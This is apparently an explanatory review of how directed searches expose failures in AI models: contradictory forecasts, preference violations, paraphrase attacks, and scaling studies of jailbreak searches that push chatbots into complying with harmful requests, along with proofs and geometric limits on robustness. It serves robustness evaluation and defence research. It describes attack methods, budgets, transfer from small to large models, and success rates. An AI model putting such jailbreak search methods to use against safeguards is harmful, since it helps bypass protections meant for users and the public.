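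A suggested number could do this by pulling both answers in the same direction. If the model would normally give an event and its opposite 50% each, and the remark pulls both answers a tenth of the way towards 70%, both become 52%. They then add up to 104%, and the bettor can guarantee a gain of 0.02, which is ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

The user's optimistic remark accompanied all 14 questions, so the answers should not have contradicted each other, even if the optimism was evidence about the stock.

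The model can answer these questions consistently. When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 at once, the profit fell almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise treats consistency within one chat as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate chats. Someone trying to exploit a model would use separate chats.

Andrews and Sarkar tested only seven remarks, all written in advance, and only on one model. Someone who tried hundreds might find much more damaging ones.

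Dragonevskiy's results for four small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) show how a low average can hide contradictions that a tester could target. Within a single question format, a bettor's median profit was below 0.03 for every model, under the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for a problem worth pursuing. But the models' answers differed between formats. A bettor who traded the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format could earn an average of 0.064 from the 7-billion-parameter model, out of a possible 0.5, and more than 0.25 on 13% of claims.

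The contradictions also clustered in certain subjects. On bets that paired a claim with its negation or a paraphrase, the same model's median profit was zero for capital cities but between 0.43 and 0.48 for the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. A tester who noticed this could easily find near-maximal contradictions by asking about mountains and rivers.

### Changing one element of a choice

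Tests of preferences show a similar contrast between random and chosen questions. Mazeika and colleagues had found preference cycles in fewer than 1% of random triples for the largest models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a harder test from outcomes on the same list. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write versions that differed in one respect, such as the severity of a recession, in a seven-step ladder from worst to best. A model that chooses an outcome over some alternative should also choose a better version of that outcome over the same alternative.

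Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options half the time. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates per model. A series passes if the win rate never falls as the version improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

These are the shares of series that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

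| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the full-size model did worse than mini in both columns. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they all chose the better one at least 95% of the time. The contradictions appeared when they compared each version with something else.

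The failure rates are far higher than Mazeika and colleagues' 1%, but this test is much stricter. Neighbouring versions are close in value, each series has six steps at which it can fail, and a drop from 10 wins in 20 to 9 counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that the win rate fell at about 9% of steps. The studies also tested different models, so the comparison shows that chosen questions can reveal contradictions that random triples mostly miss, but it doesn't show how much worse the models are than they had seemed.

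A model can also pass by ignoring the changes, because if it rejects all seven versions in favour of the alternative, the series is flat and counts as a pass. When the full-size GPT-5.4 used reasoning, its pass rate rose, but the share of series with a statistically significant upward trend fell from 77.2% to 66.3%. The same happened at the other two sizes. Some of the rise in pass rate may therefore come from flatter series rather than better-ordered preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of all the models, 80.1%, but its average win rate barely changed along the ladder, and Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the test.

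### The worst of several wordings

The simplest way to look for a model's weak points is to ask the same thing in many wordings. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) produced ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of everyday tasks and corrected them by hand. They recorded each model's average and worst scores over the 11 wordings, including the original. The score was the estimated chance that a judge model would prefer the model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's.

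From the smallest to the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the average score rose from 19.5% to 29.2%, and the worst score rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Whether the larger models were more robust depends partly on how the gains are measured, because the average rose more in percentage points but the worst score rose more in proportion.

The worst score also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. For the largest Llama 2 model, it was 29.2% with one wording, 21.0% with two, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven. A worst score means little unless the tester also reports the number of wordings.

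Cao and colleagues could not tell which wordings would work badly from either the predictability of the text or the model's internal state. When they showed the largest Llama 2 model the best and worst wordings of a request, it identified the better one only 59% of the time, and the other models did little or no better than chance. The worst wording also differed between models, so a list of bad wordings for one model would be of limited use for testing another.

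Answers and judgements also vary by chance, so the lowest of eleven scores would be low even if the wording made no difference. To separate the effect of wording from that of chance, a tester needs to repeat the original wording eleven times.

### Rewording guided by the model's answers

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, ran this control for a directed search called MASTER. The search starts with a mathematics problem that the tested model has solved, and proceeds as follows:

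1. A second language model, the rewriter, rewords the problem without changing the correct answer.
2. The tested model answers the new version.
3. A verifier, also a language model, checks that the meaning is the same and the answer is wrong.
4. If the attempt fails, the rewriter sees the answer and the verifier's verdict and tries again.

Five such conversations run in parallel, with up to three attempts each, so the search budget is 15 rewordings per problem.

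One successful rewording added a $10 vase to a problem about the price of 16 glasses, with an instruction to ignore the vase. One model calculated the correct price of $64, then added the $10 anyway and answered $74.

As a control, Hou and colleagues gave the model each original problem as many times as MASTER had tried rewording it. The table gives the share of previously solved problems on which each method produced at least one wrong answer. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

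| Tested model | Problems | Original wording repeated | MASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% |

MASTER found more failures than simple repetition in every case, but repetition still found 64% to 88% as many. Without this control, a reader might have credited the search with all the failures MASTER found.

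Hou and colleagues gave the model each rewording that had caused an error five more times to see whether the failures would recur. These repeated runs allowed answers to vary, while the main MASTER runs used a setting that makes answers almost deterministic. The DeepSeek model answered the reworded GSM8K problems correctly 54% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary problems. The rewordings therefore made errors more likely, but most of them probably didn't cause an error every time.

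GSM-Plus is a well-made fixed test of altered GSM8K problems that people helped to write. When Hou and colleagues gave GSM-Plus and MASTER the same number of attempts, GSM-Plus produced a failure on 84.0% of problems for the DeepSeek model, compared with 61.7% for MASTER. MASTER's main advantage is that it needs no human work.

The control also can't show how much the feedback helps, because it repeated the original wording. A fairer test would give the model 15 rewordings that the rewriter produced without seeing any answers.

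### Rewording what the model relies on most

A tester who can look inside a model may need far fewer attempts to find a violation. The researchers who tested Leela and Stockfish also studied a small text classifier that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. It takes a list of facts and estimates the chance that someone's rights were violated. The team took 500 cases, used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword one fact in each, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

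When they chose the fact at random, the classifier changed its decision only when its estimate had been close to 50%. They then chose the fact with the most weight in the classifier's final attention layer, which combines the facts before the decision. Half of all "no violation" decisions flipped, compared with only 7% of "violation" decisions.

Both experiments changed one fact per case, so the difference comes from choosing the right fact. Since GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the rewordings in both, its writing style can't explain the difference. The result shows that internal information can make a search much more efficient. But the classifier is far simpler than a modern language model, so we can't infer how often such a search would succeed against a current chatbot.

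### How much each method searches

The closest counterpart to KataGo's opponents is a program that learns to write questions that make a language model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes one such program, a paraphrase generator trained by reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for rewordings that differ from each other and expose inconsistent factual answers. The reward is zero if a judge model finds that a rewording changes the meaning.

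Dragonevskiy trained a small network to bet against a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The network received the model's probabilities for four pairs of related claims and four decoy pairs of unrelated claims, and had to tell them apart. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the related pairs, up from about 50% at the start. This task is narrower than writing questions because the network could only choose among the pairs it was given.

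The table ranks the methods from the least search to the most.

| Study | How it chooses questions | What it uses from the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Sarkar, Ajayi and colleagues | Fixed in advance | Nothing |
| Cao and colleagues | Eleven wordings fixed in advance | Answers, to pick the worst wording afterwards |
| Human rights classifier | One rewording of the most heavily weighted fact | Internal weights |
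| Hou and colleagues | Up to 15 rewordings, each conversation building on its earlier attempts | Every answer |
| *Hallucination-R1* | A generator that learns what causes inconsistency | Answers throughout training |

GSM-Plus showed that more search doesn't always produce more failures. The ranking matters when a test finds few failures, because passing a fixed test is no evidence of how a model would fare against someone who adapts, while withstanding a long and varied search is at least some evidence of robustness.

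### When a reworded question means something else

A rewording that changes a question's meaning may also change the correct answer. Such errors are uncommon in machine paraphrases but not negligible. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 paraphrases written by a model told to preserve every number. In 13 of them (3.25%), the numbers differed from the original. Another check found that six ended mid-sentence.

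An error rate of this size matters much more in a search than in a single test, because a search keeps any rewording that produces a different answer and so tends to select those that change the correct answer. If 3.25% of rewordings do this, the chance of at least one in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.9675¹⁵, or about 39%. Without a check on meaning, a search could then report failures on about 39% of problems even for a model that never makes a mistake.

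For this reason, Hou and colleagues' verifier is essential to their result, and it seems to have worked well. Human annotators examined 120 of the reported failures and accepted 117. But the tested models failed often, so there were many genuine failures. Suppose a much better model makes one genuine mistake in 1,000 rewordings, and the verifier lets through three rewordings that changed the correct answer. Three of the four reported failures would then be false, so reported failures need more careful checking as models improve.

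Paraphrasing can also hide failures by making a question easier. One question in the audit said that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. Its paraphrase referred instead to "the remaining 3", which removed one step of the arithmetic. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that machine paraphrases may help models more generally, either because they standardise the language or because models handle text written by other models better.

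Andrews and Sarkar largely avoid these problems. Their events are numerical ranges, and their questions come from fixed templates, so the logical relations between the events are certain.

### What is known about the newest models

No study from 2026 appears to have run a directed search for contradictions in a frontier model. The published tests of these models use fixed questions or fixed changes to questions. *Brittlebench* found that commercial frontier models were more accurate on average than open-weight models but lost about as much accuracy when the questions were changed.

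Hou and colleagues used GPT-5 to reword problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The strongest model they tested, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, failed the reworded versions of 23% of the problems it had previously solved. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is about six failures, and the team didn't report how many problems the model would have failed if given the original wording again.

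Andrews and Sarkar's method would be a good basis for a test of the newest models. A search program could vary the events and the user's remarks, keep the combinations with the highest guaranteed profit, and build new ones from them, much as the genetic search did with chess positions. The linear program would score every combination exactly, without a verifier to judge whether the meaning had changed. Scoring the same number of random combinations would show how much the search adds.

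## Experiments that vary model size and search effort

Running the same search at several budgets against models that differ mainly in size is the most direct way to test whether stronger models resist a directed search better. Several teams have now done this with language models, but most counted wrong labels or failed refusals instead of contradictions, so applying their results here takes some care.

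Wrong labels are easy to recognize as consistency violations. Suppose a model correctly marks an email as harmless, but marks it as spam once a search finds ten words of gibberish to add at the end. The correct label hasn't changed, so the model has failed a consistency check. A failed refusal is similar, because the model refuses a request in one form and answers it in another. But someone has to judge what counts as an answer, and developers train models heavily to refuse and presumably much less to give consistent probabilities. The search's success rates are therefore weak evidence about consistency in forecasts or legal rulings. How these rates change with model size and search budget is more likely to carry over.

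### Counting the effort of a search

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models, built for research and all trained on the same text, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models they used range from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned each model into a classifier for up to six tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. On unaltered emails, the smallest Pythia model was right at least 98.0% of the time and the largest at least 99.0%.

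The main search adds ten tokens to the end of an email and improves them over many rounds, using the model's internals to choose 128 variants to test in each round. The success rate is the share of emails that the model labels correctly before the search and wrongly after it, so ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

The team measured effort in three ways: the number of rounds, the number of arithmetic operations, and those operations as a share of what it took to pre-train the model. The third measure is the least obvious. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read one token and about 6N to learn from one. If the prompt is 200 tokens long, one round takes roughly:

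128 × 200 × 2N ≈ 51,000 N operations

Pre-training a Pythia model with N parameters on 300 billion tokens took 1.8 × 10¹² N operations. The number of operations in one round is also proportional to N, so a round takes about 3 × 10⁻⁸ as many operations as pre-training, whatever the size of the model. A round against the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as many operations as a round against the smallest, even if both are equally easy to fool.

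### What size does without special training

Increasing size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of choosing the longer of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed, and size mattered less there than in Pythia.

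The effect of search effort was much more regular. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate ρ rises smoothly with the computation κ spent on the search, and fitted lines of this form:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Using ten times the computation multiplies a search's odds of success by 10ᵃ, where a is the slope. If a were 0.5, for example, a search that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 3% of the time with ten times the computation and 24% with a thousand times. Larger models usually had a smaller slope, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions, including one of the three searches on spam.

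A line of this form never levels off below 100%, so if it held at every search budget, every model would eventually fail on every email, and size would affect only how much searching that took. This prediction comes from the formula, which the team fitted over a limited range, and results from other searches do level off.

### The attacker's advantage shrinks with size

Size helped most clearly after the team trained the classifiers on emails that the search had altered. This training amounted to only 0.001% of pre-training, but it cut the search's success rate against Pythia models on spam from about half to less than 10%.

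At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for this training, the attacker could keep succeeding on 2% of emails by less than doubling its own compute, so the attacker had the advantage. That advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

This comparison is between growth rates, not totals, because the attacker's figure is for a single email while the defender trains once for all of them. The protection also depended on where the added text appeared. Larger models kept most of their protection when the team moved the text to a position near the one used in training, but no model reliably did so when the text was at the start of the prompt.

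Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the same data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation needed to reduce the search's success rate on spam to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model needed about 33 times as much computation as the smallest, but this fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as a share of pre-training computation. A developer that devotes a fixed share of its training computation to safety would therefore find this target easier to reach with a larger model.

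### Expensive searches and cheap ones

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared searches that differ greatly in cost. They took 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and counted how often a search got the model to comply. The cheap search picks from eight ready-made ways of presenting a request. The expensive one works like the main search in the spam experiment and tests 128 candidates at each step. For each search, the team plotted the success rate against the total computation spent, in trillions of operations. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

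| Parameters | Cheap: computation to reach 50% | Cheap: success in 10 steps | Expensive: computation to reach 50% | Expensive: success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 98% | 173.7 | 81% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |

The computation needed to succeed on half the requests rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for the more compute-intensive search, but only 2.8-fold for the less intensive one. The increases were almost the same on a second benchmark, although some of its requests came from the first.

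A single success rate hides most of this because it counts every step equally. The more computationally intensive search needs 17.5 times as much computation as the other to reach a 50% success rate. Yet after ten steps against the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rates are 94% and 73%, which makes the two searches look like roughly comparable threats. The ten-step success rate also doesn't distinguish a model that fails at the first step from one that fails only at the tenth.

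However, the gap between 20-fold and 2.8-fold partly reflects how compute is counted. In the more compute-intensive search, most of the compute in each step goes to running the tested model on all the candidates, and this amount is proportional to the model's size. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so breaking it could take up to 15 times as much compute, even if both models failed after the same number of steps. The compute for the lighter search includes a judge that marks each answer and always has 8 billion parameters. By the paper's formula, the judge accounts for nearly all of that compute when the tested model is small.

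The success rates don't depend on this accounting, and they support the same conclusion, though the change is less dramatic. The share of requests on which the model resisted all ten steps rose from 1% to 27% against the high-effort search, and from 1% to 6% against the low-effort one.

Attackers can also avoid some of the computation needed to search a large model. Running the search on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reusing the results on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests. More searching on the small model didn't raise the success rate much further.

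Training made a bigger difference than size. The team tested one 8-billion-parameter model at four points in its training. Before the model had any training as an assistant, the low-effort search succeeded on every request. It succeeded on 50% after the first stage of assistant training and on 90% after the last.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

In a hypothetical example, a search with B queries has odds of success of √B / 100 against an older model and B / 1,000 against a newer one.

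| Queries | Older model fails | Newer model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 90.9% |

With one query, the newer model looks ten times safer. The two models' failure rates are equal at 100 queries, and by 10,000 the newer model fails almost twice as often. A tester who stopped at ten queries would recommend the newer model, and one who continued to 1,000 would recommend the older, though both measured correctly. The right choice depends on how many queries a real attacker can make.

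Ehghaghi and colleagues found a real case of crossing curves when they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. They used a search in which another language model revises the request after each failure. The original model was more robust at small budgets but less robust at larger ones. After ten steps, the search had succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version. Under the more compute-intensive search, the original was more robust at every budget, with success rates of 36% against it and 67% against the safety-trained version. So which model ranks as more robust can depend on the search method as well as the budget.

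### Bounds from searches and bounds from proofs

If a search makes a model fail on 73% of requests, at most 27% of them are safe from every possible search. A successful search therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. A proof that no permitted change can cause a failure gives a lower bound:

share proved safe ≤ share truly safe ≤ 1 − search's success rate

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied both the upper and lower bounds. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50 harmful requests, using a search that could add 20 tokens. With four of the defences, which were deterministic (they treat the same text the same way every time), the models refused 0% of the altered requests in every combination but one, where they refused 2%. These upper bounds leave almost no room for the true worst-case refusal rates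 to be lower. However, the team counted refusals by looking for set phrases and didn't check whether the answers were harmful.

Three other defences change parts of the text at random before the model processes it. Models with these defences still refused 62% to 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues think these rates overstate robustness, because the randomness disrupts the search for failures without removing them.

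To get a lower bound, they analysed a detector that flags harmful requests. In the simplest version, it hides each token with probability β, scores the result, and averages over many random repeats. Suppose that an attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ, all d of them are hidden, and the altered request then looks exactly like the original. In the remaining cases, the worst that can happen is that the score drops to zero. If the original request had an average score of p, the altered one must therefore score at least:

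p − (1 − βᵈ)

As long as this is above the level at which the detector raises an alarm, no choice of d changes can get past it.

With β = 0.25, the proofs covered 6.6 changed tokens on average when the attacker could alter only part of the text. The alarm level was an average score of 0.000046. Even with a perfect detector (p = 1), the proofs could cover at most seven changed tokens at that level, because 0.25⁸ is about 0.000015, which is below it. The search could use 20 tokens, so neither bound shows whether the defence is safe when the attacker makes between roughly seven and 20 changes. When the attacker could alter any part of the request, the proofs covered only about two changes, even for a detector built on GPT-4o. Those proofs also depend on the very sensitive alarm. In six cases that the team rechecked, raising the alarm level to 0.1 reduced the average number of covered changes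 to zero.

For short requests, the proofs can hardly be improved, because the team estimated that changing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning altogether. The proofs for longer requests could be improved more. When the team lengthened the requests by repeating each one five times, the proofs covered fewer than seven changes, although the harmful meaning could survive an estimated 14 or 15.

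### A weak search can make a model look strong

The upper bound depends on the quality of the search. Against one defended model, raising the search limit from 100 to 500 steps increased the attack success rate from 88% to 99.3%. Changing one design choice while keeping the limit at 100 steps reduced the rate from 88% to 8%.

Canale warns that a fixed attacker may find a smaller share of a stronger model's failures, which would complicate every comparison between model sizes and make progress look better than it is.

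There is good evidence that a capability mismatch between the searching model and the tested model affects results. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used one language model, the searcher, to try to make another comply with harmful requests, in more than 600 pairings. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Success dropped sharply once the tested model scored higher than the searcher. Searchers' average success also rose almost linearly with their own scores. A tester who keeps using the same searcher should therefore expect the success rate to fall as the tested models improve, while one who upgrades the searcher each time may see much less change.

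The team forecasts that human testers will become less effective for the same reason. That is plausible for attacks that rely on persuading or outwitting a model. But newer models have also had better safety training, and the study can't fully separate the effect of that training from the effect of capability. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their exam scores, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can make up for lower capability. A searcher can also be weaker than its target and still succeed, since the program that beat KataGo loses to amateurs.

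### Evidence that capacity helps

*Bigger Is Safer*, by Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), makes the most direct theoretical case for size. It concerns models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, while an adversary shifts the kinds of task they face. For a very simple model, the authors prove a bound on its average loss under the worst permitted shift:

worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + (a term of order 1/N)

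Here ρ is the size of the shift, d is the number of input variables, m is the width of the model's attention heads (which represents its capacity), N is the number of examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the first added term is the main one, a model with four times the capacity can withstand twice the shift for the same extra loss. The paper's simulations came close to this square-root rule.

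The second added term doesn't shrink as capacity grows, so the bound supports the square-root rule only up to a point, after which the model also needs more examples. The proof covers a single layer with simplified attention on linear regression tasks, so it shows that capacity can protect against worst-case shifts but not how much capacity protects a chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model labelled examples, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which the model still classified at least 70% of new cases correctly. With eight examples, that share rose from 44% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 51% at 1.5 billion and 59% at 3 billion. The paper gives the test's range as 0 to 50%, so the last two figures are presumably extrapolations. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter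 model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one (60% against 57%). In another family, a deeper model with 1.3 billion parameters did worse than one with 590 million.

Models that couldn't learn from correct examples had almost no tolerance for flipped labels. This follows partly from the definition, since a model that starts below 70% can't stay above it. Set shares of the labels were flipped without a search for the most damaging ones, so the experiment is better evidence about resistance to bad data than about resistance to a determined attacker.

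*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found similar support in image models, where the average failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Its tests included random noise, masks and standard image corruptions, which are closer to sampling difficult inputs than to a search tailored to each model.

### How far these models are from the frontier

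The largest model in the controlled comparisons of size has 14 billion parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion, or about 29 times as many. Most developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes. The Pythia models span a factor of about 1,500 in size, so another factor of 29 is a modest extrapolation. But frontier models also differ in how much data they learn from and how developers train them afterwards. Panfilov and colleagues tested closed models, including OpenAI's o3, but these date from 2025 and differ in much more than size.

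Many frontier models reason at length before they answer, which the spam classifiers didn't do. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether extra computation while answering protects models that process both images and text. The extra computation helped models that were already fairly robust and did little or nothing for the rest. Differences in model size didn't explain the results. Extra search also helped KataGo, but the opponent trained against it still won most of their games.

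## Mathematical reasons why rates can fall while violations remain

In several of the experiments with games and language models, better models made far fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, but a directed search still found mistakes with only a little more effort. There are several mathematical reasons to expect violations to remain as rates fall. Training data contains few examples of rare inputs. In a high-dimensional space, most inputs can lie close to an error even when errors are very rare. Some violations may also be too hard for anyone to find, however much they test. Real models only partly meet the assumptions behind each of these arguments. For some problems, however, a model that is right on most inputs can be used to get the right answer on every input.

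### Rare inputs get little training

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that inputs come in numbered types and that type k turns up with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model has mastered the first K types and breaks a consistency rule on every other type. The frequencies must add up to 1, which makes the constant of proportionality 6/π², or about 0.61. The violation rate is then:

rate = 0.61 × (1/(K + 1)² + 1/(K + 2)² + …) ≈ 0.61 / K

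The violation rate is about 0.6% with K = 100 and about 0.006% with K = 10,000. A tester who draws inputs at random would need about 165 draws on average to see a violation from the first model and about 16,500 from the second. Yet both models fail on every type they haven't mastered. A searcher who picks evenly among the first million types, regardless of how often each occurs, would find a violation 99.99% of the time with the first model and 99% of the time with the second.

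Further reductions in the rate also require disproportionately more data. If a model masters a type once it has seen about one example, it needs roughly 16,000 training examples to reach K = 100 and 160 million to reach K = 10,000. That is ten thousand times as much data for a hundredfold fall in the rate. If frequency were instead proportional to 1/k^1.5, which gives rare types more weight, raising K from 100 to 10,000 would cut the rate only tenfold, from 7.7% to 0.77%.

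In this model the violation rate equals the "missing mass", the combined frequency of everything absent from the training data. Dragonevskiy cites a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showing that a calibrated model that must always answer will make up some facts because of the missing mass, whatever its design.

The illustration's weak point is that it treats the types as unrelated. A model that learns a general rule can master a million rare types at once, just as a child who understands multiplication doesn't need to see every pair of numbers. Leela's low violation rate on mirrored positions probably comes from a board encoding that handles all positions alike. KataGo seems to need examples of nearly every combination of rings, so its trouble with them looks more like the illustration. How well the coverage argument applies therefore depends on how far the model generalises,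 which can differ between rules.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A second argument doesn't depend on what the training data left out. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first released as *Adversarial Spheres*) studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers representing a point in 500-dimensional space. The point is either 1 or 1.3 from the centre, and the model has to decide which. The points at distance 1 form the inner sphere and all have the same correct answer, so a model that gives two of them different answers fails a consistency check.

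The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on another 20 million. It made no errors, so by the rule of three its error rate is below 0.15 per million with 95% confidence. They then searched for errors:

1. Start from a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, the penalty for a wrong answer.
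3. Move the point back onto the sphere, so that the correct answer stays the same.
4. Repeat until the network makes an error, for up to 1,000 steps.

On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points in this space were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although some may have existed.

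A simpler network shows how a model can be this accurate and still be wrong in so many places. After a rotation of the axes, it computes a weighted sum of squares and answers "inner" if the total is below 1:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one. The network is therefore right everywhere if and only if every weight α is between 0.59 (1/1.69) and 1.

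Suppose that half the weights are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. At a random point on the inner sphere, no single square dominates, so the total is close to the average weight, 0.8. The errors cancel, and the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10³⁰. But at the point where an axis with weight 1.1 meets the inner sphere, the total is 1.1 and the answer is wrong. The violation rate depends on something like the average weight, so it can be very low even though one bad weight is enough for a searcher to find a violation.

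Gilmer and colleagues saw this when they trained such a network on only a million examples. It made no errors on 20 million random points, although well over half of its 500 weights were outside the safe range. The paper gives two sets of figures, one with 325 weights outside the range and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and the other with 394 and 10⁻¹¹. When they gave the network fresh examples throughout training, all the weights ended up inside the range and no errors remained.

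Another run started from a perfect set of weights and continued training. The average loss kept falling, but the worst loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training can lower the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points while some of its weights drift out of the safe range. Further training can therefore create new violations, which the coverage model doesn't allow for.

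### How far away can the errors be?

For this task, Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far any model's errors can be from a typical point. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. An older theorem in geometry shows that, for a given μ, the errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a cap, a round region centred on a pole.

Even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The height of a random point above the equator approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions this is 0.045, so nearly all of the sphere lies within 0.13 of the equator. A cap that covers a share μ must start at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations, the height that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. Since typical points are near the equator, this height is also roughly their distance from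 the cap:

greatest average distance to an error ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

| Error rate | Greatest average distance in 500 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles the distance. In 50,000 dimensions, every distance in the table would be a tenth as large.

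The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever errors were common enough to measure, the distances were close to this limit for all three designs. The very accurate network from the first experiment fell somewhat short of the limit. Its error rate on the inner sphere allowed an average distance of at least 0.22, but the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

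The limit doesn't apply when the error rate is exactly zero, and the network with 500 correct weights solves this task perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the same data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while any pair that includes an outer point is farther apart. So linking all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 separates the inner sphere from the outer one, and a small nudge to a point doesn't change its links.

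A bigger problem is that real data isn't spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors on these images could therefore be about five times as far away as they are, and other researchers had already made such networks more robust without making them more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that sphere geometry is probably not enough to explain the errors people find in practice. That seems right to me, but only for images, because nobody has measured the corresponding distances for forecasting questions.

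### Text and boards

Language models and game engines take lists of symbols as input, and the natural distance between two lists is the number of entries that differ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the geometric argument to such lists, assuming the entries are independent. Its results cover any "bad" set of inputs. If that set is the inputs that produce a violation, its probability ε is the violation rate.

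The proof is short. For each input, count how many entries one would have to change to reach a violation, and call the average of this count a. Changing one entry changes the count by at most one. A standard inequality shows that such a count rarely falls far below its average, and in particular that it equals zero with a probability of at most e^(−2a²/n), where n is the length of the list. But the count is zero exactly when the input is already a violation, which has probability ε. Therefore ε ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and rearranging gives:

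a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε) / 2)

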